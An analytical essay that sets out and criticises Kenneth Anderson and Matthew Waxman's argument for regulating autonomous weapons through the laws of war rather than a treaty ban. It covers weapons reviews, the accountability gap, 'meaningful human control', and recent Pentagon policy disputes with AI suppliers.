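# Criticisms of Matthew Waxman's laws-of-war approach to autonomous weapons, and its influence

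## What Anderson and Waxman argue

A Pentagon directive of November 2012 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no further action by an operator. Since that year, two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, have argued that states should govern these weapons by adapting the laws of war rather than try to ban them by treaty. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, are the international rules on how armed forces may fight. Many of their opponents want a preemptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons before armies use them widely. Diplomats have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

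Anderson teaches international law at American University in Washington, and Waxman teaches at Columbia. According to his Columbia Law School biography, *Professor Matt Waxman*, he held senior posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council under George W. Bush before joining Columbia in 2008. A Council on Foreign Relations profile, *Matthew C. Waxman*, gives his Pentagon title as deputy assistant secretary of defense for detainee affairs. By Columbia's account, in that job in 2005 he pressed for full compliance with the Geneva Conventions at military detention sites.

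### Four texts, 2012 to 2017

Anderson and Waxman first set out their position in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a draft dated 5 April 2012 that *Policy Review* published that December. They begin by predicting that armies will inevitably come to use lethal autonomous machines, but in small steps. Their example is an armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city. At first the robot looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Because an enemy could jam the radio link, engineers then remove it and leave the robot to its own programming. Nobody in this example ever decides to build a robot soldier, which is why Anderson and Waxman doubt that treaty drafters could ever agree on where to draw the line. They recommend a slower, less formal process,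 in which the United States would work out principles in its own weapons programmes, explain them publicly in spite of its habit of secrecy, and persuade first its allies and then other states to accept them.

A year later, Anderson and Waxman expanded the essay into *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Human Rights Watch had since called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and the Hoover paper, subtitled *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*, is more combative as a result. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014), published in a journal of the US Naval War College, gives the fullest version of the legal argument. Daniel Reisner, their co-author, had headed the international law department of the Israel Defense Forces. Anderson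 and Waxman restated the case in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), a chapter of an Oxford handbook on law and technology.

The four texts agree on nearly everything, but Anderson and Waxman's position changes on two points, one of which is treaties. In 2012 they call ambitions for a multilateral treaty "misguided". By 2014 they grant that states will probably need "some form of international instrument" eventually, and in 2017 they name a new protocol to the CCW as its most likely form. They want the instrument to codify standards on which states have already converged, and they still do not want a ban.

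Anderson and Waxman also change their answer to the moral objection that only a person should ever decide to kill. In 2012 they say little more than that one either accepts this principle or does not. From 2013 they counter it with the principle that what matters is how well a combatant performs, whether human or machine.

### The law they rely on

Most of the rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. Anderson and Waxman think that the United States very likely accepts the relevant parts anyway as customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than their signatures. One group of rules determines whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and the other determines whether a particular use of an otherwise lawful weapon is unlawful.

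To be lawful in itself, a weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature. Under Article 51(4) of the Protocol, this rules out, among other things, any means of attack that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective. The weapon also must not by its nature cause combatants unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury (Article 35(2)). The usual example is a shell filled with glass shards, which would not show up on an X-ray of the wound. Finally, the weapon's harmful effects must be controllable (Article 51(4)(c)). Biological weapons fail this test because nobody can contain a virus after its release. Anderson and colleagues stress that lawyers apply these tests to the uses a weapon was designed for. Firing a rifle into a crowd is a crime, for example, but rifles remain legal. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that very few weapons fail these tests.

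The rules on use are more demanding in practice. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. A court or an investigator must judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. Proportionality is especially hard to apply because there is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Anderson and Waxman call the comparison "apples and oranges" in several texts, and they report that some military lawyers reason from earlier strikes, looking for similarities and differences.

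A weapons review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the state's lawyers would need test results showing what the system can and cannot do in particular surroundings. They can approve a weapon for use on the open sea but not in a town. According to Anderson and Waxman, who cite their own interviews, Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber weapons more recently.

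It is less clear how firmly Article 36 binds a state outside the Protocol, and Anderson and Waxman became more cautious on this point. In 2012 they wrote that the United States almost certainly regards the article as customary law. In 2014, mentioning that former American and Israeli officials were among the authors, they wrote that neither country seemed to have taken an official view on every aspect of it, though both had long conducted similar reviews.

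### Why autonomy alone makes no weapon unlawful

A lawyer can apply the three tests of whether a weapon is lawful in itself to a machine that picks its own targets. The machine is not indiscriminate by nature if its operators can supply it with information reliable enough to aim it at lawful targets, even if a program makes the final decision. The rule on unnecessary suffering concerns what the munition does to a body, and a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target.

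Controllability is a harder issue. Anderson and colleagues concede that engineers cannot fully predict the behaviour of some complex systems, especially those that learn or work with probabilities. One could object that such a weapon is uncontrolled by definition. They reply in a footnote that the rule concerns uncontrollable effects, such as those of a disease, and not an uncontrolled weapon. This may well be the right reading of Article 51(4)(c), but it leaves concerns about unpredictable machines entirely to the rules on how weapons are used.

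Anderson and Waxman conclude that autonomy is not unlawful in itself. They rely heavily on the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who reached the same conclusion in their article *Out of the Loop* (2013). Anderson and Waxman acknowledge in the Oxford chapter that experts still debate the point.

If a weapon is not unlawful in itself, its legality depends on where and how an army uses it. In all the texts from 2013 on, Anderson and Waxman contrast infantry fighting in a city with an autonomous system attacking a submarine or shooting down missiles aimed at a ship. At sea there are few civilians or none, so distinction is hardly an issue and there is little civilian harm to weigh against military advantage. In a city, civilians and combatants are mixed together, so the same system might be lawful at sea and unlawful there. Anderson and Waxman think it a mistake to begin with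 the city, as critics tend to, because a lawful autonomous weapon would be hardest to design for that setting, "if even possible". They point out that the systems nearest to autonomy in 2013, such as the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, were human-supervised defences against missiles and other projectiles.

Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that using autonomous weapons lawfully in cities is an unsolved problem. To apply proportionality, a program would have to estimate the civilian harm and military advantage of a strike, compare the two, and hold fire if the harm was "excessive" by some set standard. Someone would have to assign values to different targets and categories of people, and decide how confident the program must be before it fires. In 2013 they judged that engineers were "a long way off" from building this for places full of civilians. In 2017 they wrote that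 no existing weapon could assess civilian status or estimate harm as part of its own targeting decisions.

Anderson and Waxman address this difficulty with hard rules. They expect early autonomous weapons to follow these rules rather than weigh anything. A responsible state would program the weapon not to fire, or to get a human operator's approval first, if it identifies any human within a specified radius of the target. The advantage is that such a weapon can be lawful without being able to make legal judgments, because it would not fire in many cases where the law would let a soldier shoot. In the Oxford chapter's version, the weapon does not fire if it detects any *civilian*. That is a weaker example because the weapon would have to tell civilians from fighters, which Anderson and Waxman say no weapon could yet do. The 2013 version needs only a sensor that reliably finds people, though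 even that is difficult in rubble or behind walls.

Before anyone switches the weapon on, a commander also has to consider whether civilians are likely to be nearby, how much military value the attack has, and what the weapon can and cannot do. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect people to do much of the legal analysis even when the weapon is fully autonomous.

The Hoover paper describes an autonomous weapon that would be unlawful. The system, perhaps made in China or Russia, would shoot at whatever is firing a weapon in a crowded city and take no account of bystanders. Anderson and Waxman expect someone to build and sell such a system because it is much simpler to make than a lawful one.

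### The position in four premises

The Anderson–Waxman position comes down to four premises.

1. Existing law suffices. States can apply it through weapons reviews before they field a weapon and through commanders' judgment when they use it.
2. Machines may come to cause less civilian harm than soldiers do. They feel no fear, panic or desire for revenge, and they may be able to aim more precisely and use less force.
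3. Results matter, not whether a human or a machine decides. Rules should favour whichever causes less harm, with no prior preference for the human, a principle one can call human–machine neutrality.
4. A ban would fail, because the states most likely to build these weapons would not respect it and its drafters could not settle what it covered. Norms should grow gradually among states instead.

One premise could be true even if another were false. The legal claim in the first, for example, could hold even if machines never matched a careful soldier, since states would then have to keep autonomous weapons at sea, in the air or in empty desert. Anderson and Waxman mostly present the second as something that "may" happen, and they qualify the humanitarian gains with "assuming there are any such gains". But part of their case against a ban depends on this premise. They argue that a ban would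 give up weapons that might have spared civilians, and the strength of that objection depends on how likely such weapons are to work. Because of their neutrality, they also oppose any rule that requires "meaningful human control" for its own sake, since such a rule would apply even where a machine did less harm.

Human Rights Watch disputes nearly all of this in a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and published on 19 November 2012. It defines fully autonomous weapons to include those with a human supervisor whose oversight is too limited to count. It accepts that such weapons did not yet exist, but holds that they could not comply with distinction, proportionality or military necessity, because these rules often call for human judgment. A soldier who has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy must understand what the other person intends,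 "something a robot could not do". Human Rights Watch also argues that robots would lack compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that a dictator could turn them on his own people without fear of mutiny. Leaders who risked no troops might go to war more readily, and civilians would then suffer more of the harm. If a robot killed unlawfully, it is hard to see whom a court could fairly punish. Human Rights Watch therefore asks states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding treaty and national laws. It also wants any technology that could lead to such weapons to be reviewed from the start of development, but it does not think that reviews by the states that want the weapons can replace a ban.

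## Whether the approach trusts militaries too much

Under the law that Anderson and Waxman consider sufficient, armed forces mostly check themselves. A defence ministry's lawyers decide whether a new weapon is lawful, a commander decides whether to use it, and the same armed forces usually investigate if civilians die. Critics object to all three arrangements.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon. It creates no outside body to check the result, and it does not require a state to publish its findings or even announce that it held a review. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but only a small minority have disclosed that they have a standing review procedure.

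Anderson and Waxman themselves warn that if lawyers first see a weapon when it is finished, after the government has spent heavily on it, the review may become "a matter of justification at the back end". They want legal review to start during research and development. Anderson and colleagues add that lawyers should work with engineers in private firms from the outset and turn legal requirements into criteria that tests can measure. Starting earlier addresses the complaint about timing, but the lawyers still work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and a lawyer who has helped to design a weapon for five years may find it harder to reject.

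A review also depends on the quality of its tests. Anderson and colleagues quote a 2014 Red Cross report which found it unclear how anyone could adequately test autonomous weapons, since no standard methods existed. They also argue that states could easily evade a ban, because engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. States could evade reviews in the same way, by reviewing the supervised version and removing the supervisor later. The change ought to trigger a new review, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether one took place.

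Anderson and Waxman want the United States to publish its vetting procedures, including the standards and metrics, and to share test results with its military allies. They also want campaign groups to press governments for this information. But they concede that the United States "cannot be very open publicly with the results of its tests", because adversaries would learn what its weapons can do. Allied lawyers could be an effective check, particularly if their own troops had to fight alongside the weapon. However, allies may want to buy the same weapon, and the civilians most at risk from it probably live outside those allied countries. Outsiders could read the published procedures but would have to guess how American lawyers had applied them in any given case.

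In their Oxford chapter, Anderson and Waxman put the burden of proof on the critics and ask how the existing system of review has failed. The question is reasonable, but secrecy makes it nearly impossible to answer, and also makes it hard to show that the system works. Their two examples of rejected weapons rest on private interviews. States also banned one of the two, blinding lasers, by treaty in October 1995, and Anderson and colleagues call this the leading example of a ban on an advanced weapon that nobody had yet deployed. Because of the treaty, it is hard to say how much the review achieved on its own.

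Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) criticises the regulatory approach. Its main author, Bonnie Docherty, who taught at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, cites Anderson and Waxman's Hoover paper as an example of regulation through informal, gradually developed standards. She argues that limits of this kind fail once a weapon is in the arsenal, and gives cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, as a precedent. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas.

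This is a good objection to Anderson and Waxman's favourite examples, which are also set in places without civilians. It is weaker as evidence about legal reviews, because Docherty does not claim that any government's lawyers had approved cluster munitions only for deserts. Her example shows that armies used a weapon outside the setting its defenders had in mind, but not that they would disobey an explicit condition in a legal review.

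### The commander's discretion

A review assesses the weapon and not each use of it, so much depends on the commander. The law judges commanders by whether they acted reasonably and in good faith. Anderson and colleagues stress that the duty to take feasible precautions gives commanders "reasonable discretion". Human Rights Watch, on the other side of the debate, quotes a US Air Force guide that calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination" and a Red Cross commentary that calls it a matter of common sense and good faith.

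Commanders have the same discretion when they order an artillery barrage, so the complaint so far applies to the laws of war in general. Autonomy makes it more serious because the commander has to judge the machine as well as the target, possibly hours before the attack and without knowing exactly what the machine will encounter. Anderson and colleagues concede that people may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system behaved, even afterwards. Since the law judges a commander on the information available to him, one who understands little about his weapon may be harder to fault than one who understands it well.

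Anderson and colleagues reply that soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they don't understand, and that a general grasp of what it can and cannot do is enough. More usefully, they propose that the international instrument they think states will eventually need could set out what information a commander must have, and what questions he must ask, before using an autonomous weapon. This would narrow his discretion considerably, because ignorance would no longer be an excuse. However, they are in no hurry for that instrument, so commanders could use these weapons for years without it.

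### Who is responsible when civilians die

Critics worry that no person could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, a concern they call the accountability gap. For example, suppose an army has a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without human approval. The army's lawyers have approved it for open country with few civilians. A commander sends it over a valley that looked empty on the previous day's reconnaissance, but overnight a family of five has set out across the valley with a tractor and trailer. The drone misidentifies the tractor as a military vehicle and kills the whole family.

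The operator switched the drone on without intending to commit a crime. A crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and Human Rights Watch points out that a machine can commit only the act. The group argues that the operator would be directly responsible only if he had used the drone intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians.

But a pilot who honestly mistook the tractor for an armoured vehicle would probably not be a war criminal either. Autonomy matters more if children are sitting on the trailer in plain view. A pilot who sees them and fires anyway has committed a crime. If a drone fires after its cameras record the same scene, a court may have no one to convict, because the drone has no state of mind and the operator may know nothing about the children.

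**The commander** might seem an easier target, since the law can punish superiors for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of their subordinates. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this doctrine, known as command responsibility, to a machine:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know. It is unclear whether one drone's mistake last month would count as a warning about every drone of that model.
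- He must have failed to prevent or punish it. Nobody can punish a drone, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- He must have had effective control, which he may lose if the radio link fails.

Treating the drone as a weapon rather than a subordinate can avoid most of these problems. Anderson and colleagues take this view, writing that the commander is responsible for an operation, including the choice of weapons. A court would then ask whether he was at fault in sending the drone at all. Human Rights Watch thinks this changes little, because he would still need to have intended the crime or at least known of it. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof instead describes the gap as arising when no individual acted "intentionally or recklessly". On her account, a commander who had heard that refugees were crossing the valley and sent the drone anyway might well be guilty.

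The commander in the example had heard no such thing. He relied on recent reconnaissance and used the drone in the kind of terrain for which lawyers had approved it. Their review was supposed to protect the family, but it is now evidence that he acted reasonably. He would be much easier to hold to account if the rules had required him to check the valley again within an hour of launch.

**The programmer** did not intend the deaths and had probably never heard of the valley. Many people will have written parts of the software, and each can blame another. In the Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman suggest that accountability might improve here, because investigators can examine the value judgments that programmers wrote into code but not a soldier's thoughts. This may be true of a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from people. It is less convincing for a system that has learned from data,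 and it is hard to reconcile with the later concession that nobody may be able to reconstruct what such a system did. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* likewise argues that inscrutable algorithms make it very hard to prove intent or negligence by developers, commanders or users.

The family's relatives could sue the manufacturer instead, but Human Rights Watch says they would almost certainly lose in the United States. A contractor is immune if it built the weapon to precise specifications that the government had approved and did not hide a known danger. It is also immune from claims that arise from combat. Even without these immunities, the relatives would have to prove that the weapon was defective. The deaths alone would not prove this, because the laws of war allow some incidental civilian deaths.

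**The state** that sent the drone is the easiest to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch concedes that this would be relatively simple, and Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique problems for the law of state responsibility. But this might not help the relatives much, because the US government has waived its immunity from some lawsuits but not from those over policy decisions, combat or harm in a foreign country, and other governments have similar protection. The relatives' own government could take up the claim, if it is willing and strong enough.

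Most of these obstacles to a lawsuit have nothing to do with autonomy, as one of Human Rights Watch's own examples shows. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, decided to shoot down an Iranian airliner. Although people made the decision, the courts rejected claims by the victims' heirs against the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Human Rights Watch's argument is therefore much stronger for criminal law, where autonomy can remove a defendant who would otherwise have existed, than for civil law, where the victims of ordinary weapons fare just as badly.

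Anderson and Waxman do not really deny that there is an accountability gap. In the Oxford chapter they put the objection almost as strongly as Human Rights Watch does, and grant that there might be nobody left to hold accountable. But they argue that individual criminal liability is only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. They think these laws protect people best when they bind a warring side as a whole, through its operational planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews, and through sanctions and other pressure if it breaks them. They would not give up weapons that reduced the harm of war just to ensure that someone could always be blamed.

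Anderson and Waxman are probably right that careful planning saves more civilians than prosecuting individuals does. But armies do their own planning, write their own rules of engagement and conduct their own reviews, so these measures will not reassure anyone who distrusts armies. Sanctions would be an outside check, but Anderson and Waxman give no example of sanctions that made a powerful state fight more lawfully. Prosecuting individuals is also part of the existing law that they call sufficient, since the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) treats state and individual responsibility as complementary, with different functions. If that is right, more of one cannot simply make up for less of the other.

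Tim McFarland rejects the idea of an accountability gap in *Accountability*, a chapter of a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict. Marta Bo, in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), denies that such gaps are inevitable, though she is also sceptical of claims that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. Both differ from Anderson and Waxman, who accept that fewer deaths may come with an accountability gap.

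Human Rights Watch concludes that states should close the gap with a ban, but the criminal-law argument alone doesn't show that a ban is needed. States could instead make it a crime to use an autonomous weapon outside its approved conditions, or without up-to-date information about civilians. Such a law would cover many cases in which someone was careless, though it would not produce a defendant in every case. Anderson and Waxman could accept it without changing much of their position, but their reply about collective responsibility does not call for one.

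### When a government loosens its own limits

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the source of the definition of an autonomous weapon system, is the closest existing example of what Anderson and Waxman recommend. As they describe the 2012 text, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets testing and training rules meant to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. It does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept the definition and the phrase about human judgment. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they are fielded. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

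The directive is an internal policy, and the department that wrote it can rewrite it. Anderson and Waxman favour public commitments of this type, and in 2013 they pointed to American policies on cluster munitions and landmines as models. Later administrations loosened both policies. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than one per cent of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. President Obama restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump cancelled the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored most of it in 2022. Anderson and Waxman could reply that the legal minimum set by the laws of war did not change in any of these years. But they also expect declared policies to build shared norms over time, and other states have less reason to follow a norm that the United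 States may abandon after its next election.

In February 2026 the Pentagon also rejected limits set by one of its suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did not want the armed forces to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged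 this in court.

The Pentagon had a point, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. It was also rejecting an additional limit set by a private company, while leaving the law and its own directive in place. Amodei objected on grounds of reliability and did not argue that machines must never decide to kill. Anderson and Waxman would also judge a weapon by how well it performs. The Pentagon and Amodei disagreed about who should decide whether a system is good enough, and the Pentagon held that the law and its own policies already settle that question.

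OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI published contract language that bars the use of its systems to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract language cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so that version was still the Pentagon's policy at that point. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate.

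## Human control and the forecast that machines may do better

Many critics want a stricter rule than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Their proposed rule, "meaningful human control", would require a person to keep real control over the use of force. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. Diplomats and academics took up the term without agreeing on exactly what it requires.

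Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) sets out one of the stricter requirements for human control. A person must control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, and careful programming and deployment are not enough. The Pentagon's rule, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes as US policy, is less strict. The drone that killed the family in the valley could pass the Pentagon's test because a commander had judged the valley suitable for it, but it would fail Human Rights Watch's test because nobody looked at the tractor before the drone fired.

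In their Oxford chapter, most of which they wrote in 2015, Anderson and Waxman caution against "meaningful human control" on the grounds that the phrase hides disagreement and that it conflicts with how the laws of war work.

### Whether the phrase means anything

Anderson and Waxman suspect that the phrase is popular because it is ambiguous. The United States could accept it and say that its weapons already have the proper amount of human control. Campaigners would take it to mean that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. Other military powers might promote the phrase while secretly building autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman expect a treaty based on such wording to end in disappointment.

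This objection has held up fairly well. *Human-controllable AI* reported in 2025 that the term still had no universally accepted definition. But it is an odd complaint from defenders of the existing law, which also relies on vague terms when it forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions. "Appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful". A better version of the objection is that lawyers have had decades to work out what "excessive" means in practice and have barely started on "meaningful".

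The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini tried to define the standard in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They think a person should be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, that a court should be able to hold that person responsible, and that a moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and the setting. Under their model, the strictest level applies by default, and states can relax it only for exceptions that they list in an international agreement. Missile defences are an obvious candidate for an exception.

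A state that accepted this scheme could not simply declare its own weapons compliant, so the scheme answers much of the complaint about ambiguity. States would still have to bargain over the list of exceptions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a control requirement, and prefers to speak of human "command". The scheme weakens this objection too, because there is much less of a paradox if the restrictions are loose where autonomy is most useful and least dangerous.

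### Whether the law cares who decides

Anderson and Waxman also object that meaningful human control does not fit the structure of the law. They argue that necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity all limit the effects of fighting on people, whereas a requirement of meaningful human control would prescribe a way of fighting even when it led to more deaths. They propose human–machine neutrality instead, which favours whichever of the two causes less harm.

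Their list of principles leaves out precautions, which they discuss elsewhere in the same chapter. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who skips this check breaks the rule even if, by luck, no civilian dies. The laws of war therefore already regulate how people make decisions as well as the results.

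Peter Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) takes this idea much further. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was replying by name to Anderson and Waxman's first essay. He argues that the law already implies that only people should decide to kill, because it requires soldiers to consider the human cost of what they do and not merely to produce a correct answer.

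Asaro's best example is the Red Cross guidance on when a civilian loses protection by taking part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A man who shoots to defend his family does not meet the last condition, but a man who shoots for a militia does. To tell them apart, a soldier has to interpret what each man is doing and why. Asaro concludes that a machine that did this better than any soldier should advise soldiers, not replace them.

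Asaro is right that the drafters of these treaties had human fighters in mind, but they knew of no other kind, so it doesn't follow that they prohibited autonomous weapons. Whether a person has made the judgment Asaro wants also depends on what counts as one attack. A person has made it if the attack is the commander's decision to send a weapon into an area, but not if each shot is a separate attack. Human Rights Watch takes the second view, because whether a strike is proportionate depends on conditions at the moment of the strike. The difference hardly matters for a torpedo that finds its target five minutes after launch, but it matters a great deal for a drone that searches for targets for a day.

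Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can understand neither the value of a life nor what it means to lose one, and that letting it decide to kill violates the victim's dignity however accurate it is. This argument does not depend on the wording of any treaty. The group cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 per cent opposed developing and using autonomous weapons. The most common reason, which 34 per cent of all respondents gave, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

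One difficulty is that victims of ordinary warfare receive little dignity of this sort. A gunner who shells a map reference ten miles away knows nothing about the people there. Unlike a machine, though, he could refuse to fire out of conscience.

Anderson and Waxman accept that there is "something of genuine moral concern" in leaving the decision to a machine. But they think dignity must at some point give way if the machine clearly kills fewer people. They also expect people used to driverless cars to accept autonomous weapons more readily. That prediction is doubtful because a weapon is usually meant to hit someone, which a driverless car is designed to avoid.

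Their reply on dignity also concedes more than their principle allows. If dignity gives way only at some point, it must count for something before that point, so a machine that was only very slightly better than a soldier should not replace him. Yet strict neutrality would favour the machine even if it saved one life in a million attacks.

### Whether anyone can supervise the weapon

Anderson and Waxman expect commanders to do much of the legal analysis, and they think the real debate is about regulating how people and machines work together. It would therefore be unfair to say that they dismiss human control. But they also recognise that a supervisor may be able to do very little. In the Hoover paper, they imagine armed surveillance robots on a raid like the one that killed Osama bin Laden. A remote observer would serve as a failsafe, "but with very little time to override programmed commands".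 They add that people think too slowly to deal with several fast missiles at once.

The Patriot, one of their own examples of a supervised weapon, had already shown that supervision may achieve little. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

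Asaro draws the opposite lesson from this problem. He writes that a poorly trained person who presses a button to approve each target on a scrolling list "may be no better than an automaton". He therefore wants designers to give operators enough time, training and information to make a real decision. Anderson and Waxman expect the human role to shrink as combat speeds up, and they see no reason to slow a weapon down just to preserve that role. They value human control almost entirely as a means of preventing harm.

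### A worked example

Suppose that human-run strikes kill 10 civilians by mistake in every 100 attacks, and that autonomous strikes against the same kinds of target in the same places kill 6. Under Anderson and Waxman's principle, the army should clearly use the autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch would still prohibit it, even if the figure were 1 instead of 6, because no person controls the individual attacks. The group mostly denies that a machine could ever achieve such figures. If one did, the group would have to accept the extra deaths from human-run strikes as a consequence of its principle.

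Asaro would let the machine advise a soldier. If the soldier always followed the advice, the figure would stay at 6, but he would be little more than Asaro's button-presser. If he thought for himself, he would sometimes overrule the machine rightly and sometimes wrongly, so the figure might fall to 4 or rise to 8. Anderson and Waxman could not object to a figure of 4, since their principle covers "some combination of the two". This option fails when nobody has time to consider the advice, which is most likely in missile defence, where the target is another machine.

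Suppose the army measured the 6 deaths in open desert. Civilians were near the target in only 12 of the 100 attacks, and in half of those 12 attacks the weapon killed one person. In a city with civilians near every target, the same error rate would mean 50 deaths per 100 attacks. The true figure would probably be higher, because a city is harder for a machine to interpret. If soldiers in the city still killed 10 per 100 attacks, neutrality would favour the soldiers.

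Anderson and Waxman would agree, because they insist on judging a weapon in its setting. But their principle requires a lot of evidence, because each setting needs comparable figures for people and machines. The armed forces that want the weapon will usually be the ones collecting those figures.

A software fault is a harder case. When one artillery crew misreads a map, the other crews do not all misread it too, but every copy of a program contains the same fault. Suppose the autonomous weapon kills 1 civilian per 100 attacks in a normal week, but in one week out of 20 a bad update raises this to 101. The average is still 6:

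0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 101 = 6

An army that carried out 1,000 attacks in the bad week would kill about 1,010 civilians. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a ten-week trial would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no bad week. If it contained none, the army would believe that its weapon killed 1 civilian per 100 attacks.

On average the machine still does better than the soldiers, who kill 10. Engineers could also correct every copy once they found the fault, which nobody can do with soldiers. But a principle of minimising harm does not settle whether to accept a higher average to avoid a disaster. The army does not have to choose between the two, because a person with the authority and information to ground every unit on the first day could prevent most of the deaths. This is the first job that Amoroso and Tamburrini give to human control. Some human control can therefore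 be justified by its effects, on Anderson and Waxman's own terms.

### Are Anderson and Waxman too optimistic about technology?

The example assumed that a machine could reduce the figure to 6. In 2012 Human Rights Watch doubted that even "strong" artificial intelligence that tried to mimic human thought could do this.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, criticises Anderson and Waxman on technical grounds. They had written that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality, but they cited only Ronald Arkin. According to Sharkey, Arkin was researching neither problem. He had proposed software to stop a robot from firing unlawfully, but it relied on other systems to identify civilians, and nobody had yet built those systems. The design included a number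 called "guilt" that rose with each violation and disabled the weapon at a set limit, a mechanism Sharkey compares to a thermostat.

Sharkey thinks robots lack three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors can detect a human but not much more, nobody can define "civilian" precisely enough to program it, and robots lack the common sense to understand what is happening on a battlefield. His example of a weapon with some ability to discriminate is Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. It cannot tell whether a radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or is on the roof of a school.

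He also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. A computer can help choose a bomb that kills 50 children in a nearby school instead of 200, but it cannot decide whether the target is worth those 50 lives.

Some of this is now outdated. Sharkey compared a program to a knitting pattern, in which someone must specify every step, but modern systems learn categories from examples without a written definition. They can also interpret photographs and reason about unfamiliar situations, so it is much harder to argue that machines cannot acquire common sense. However, people still have to choose and label the examples, and they disagree about who counts as a civilian. The largest models also run in data centres, which a drone cannot contact if the enemy jams its radio. The hard problem of proportionality is partly one of values, and someone must still decide what a military advantage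 is worth, however capable the computer is.

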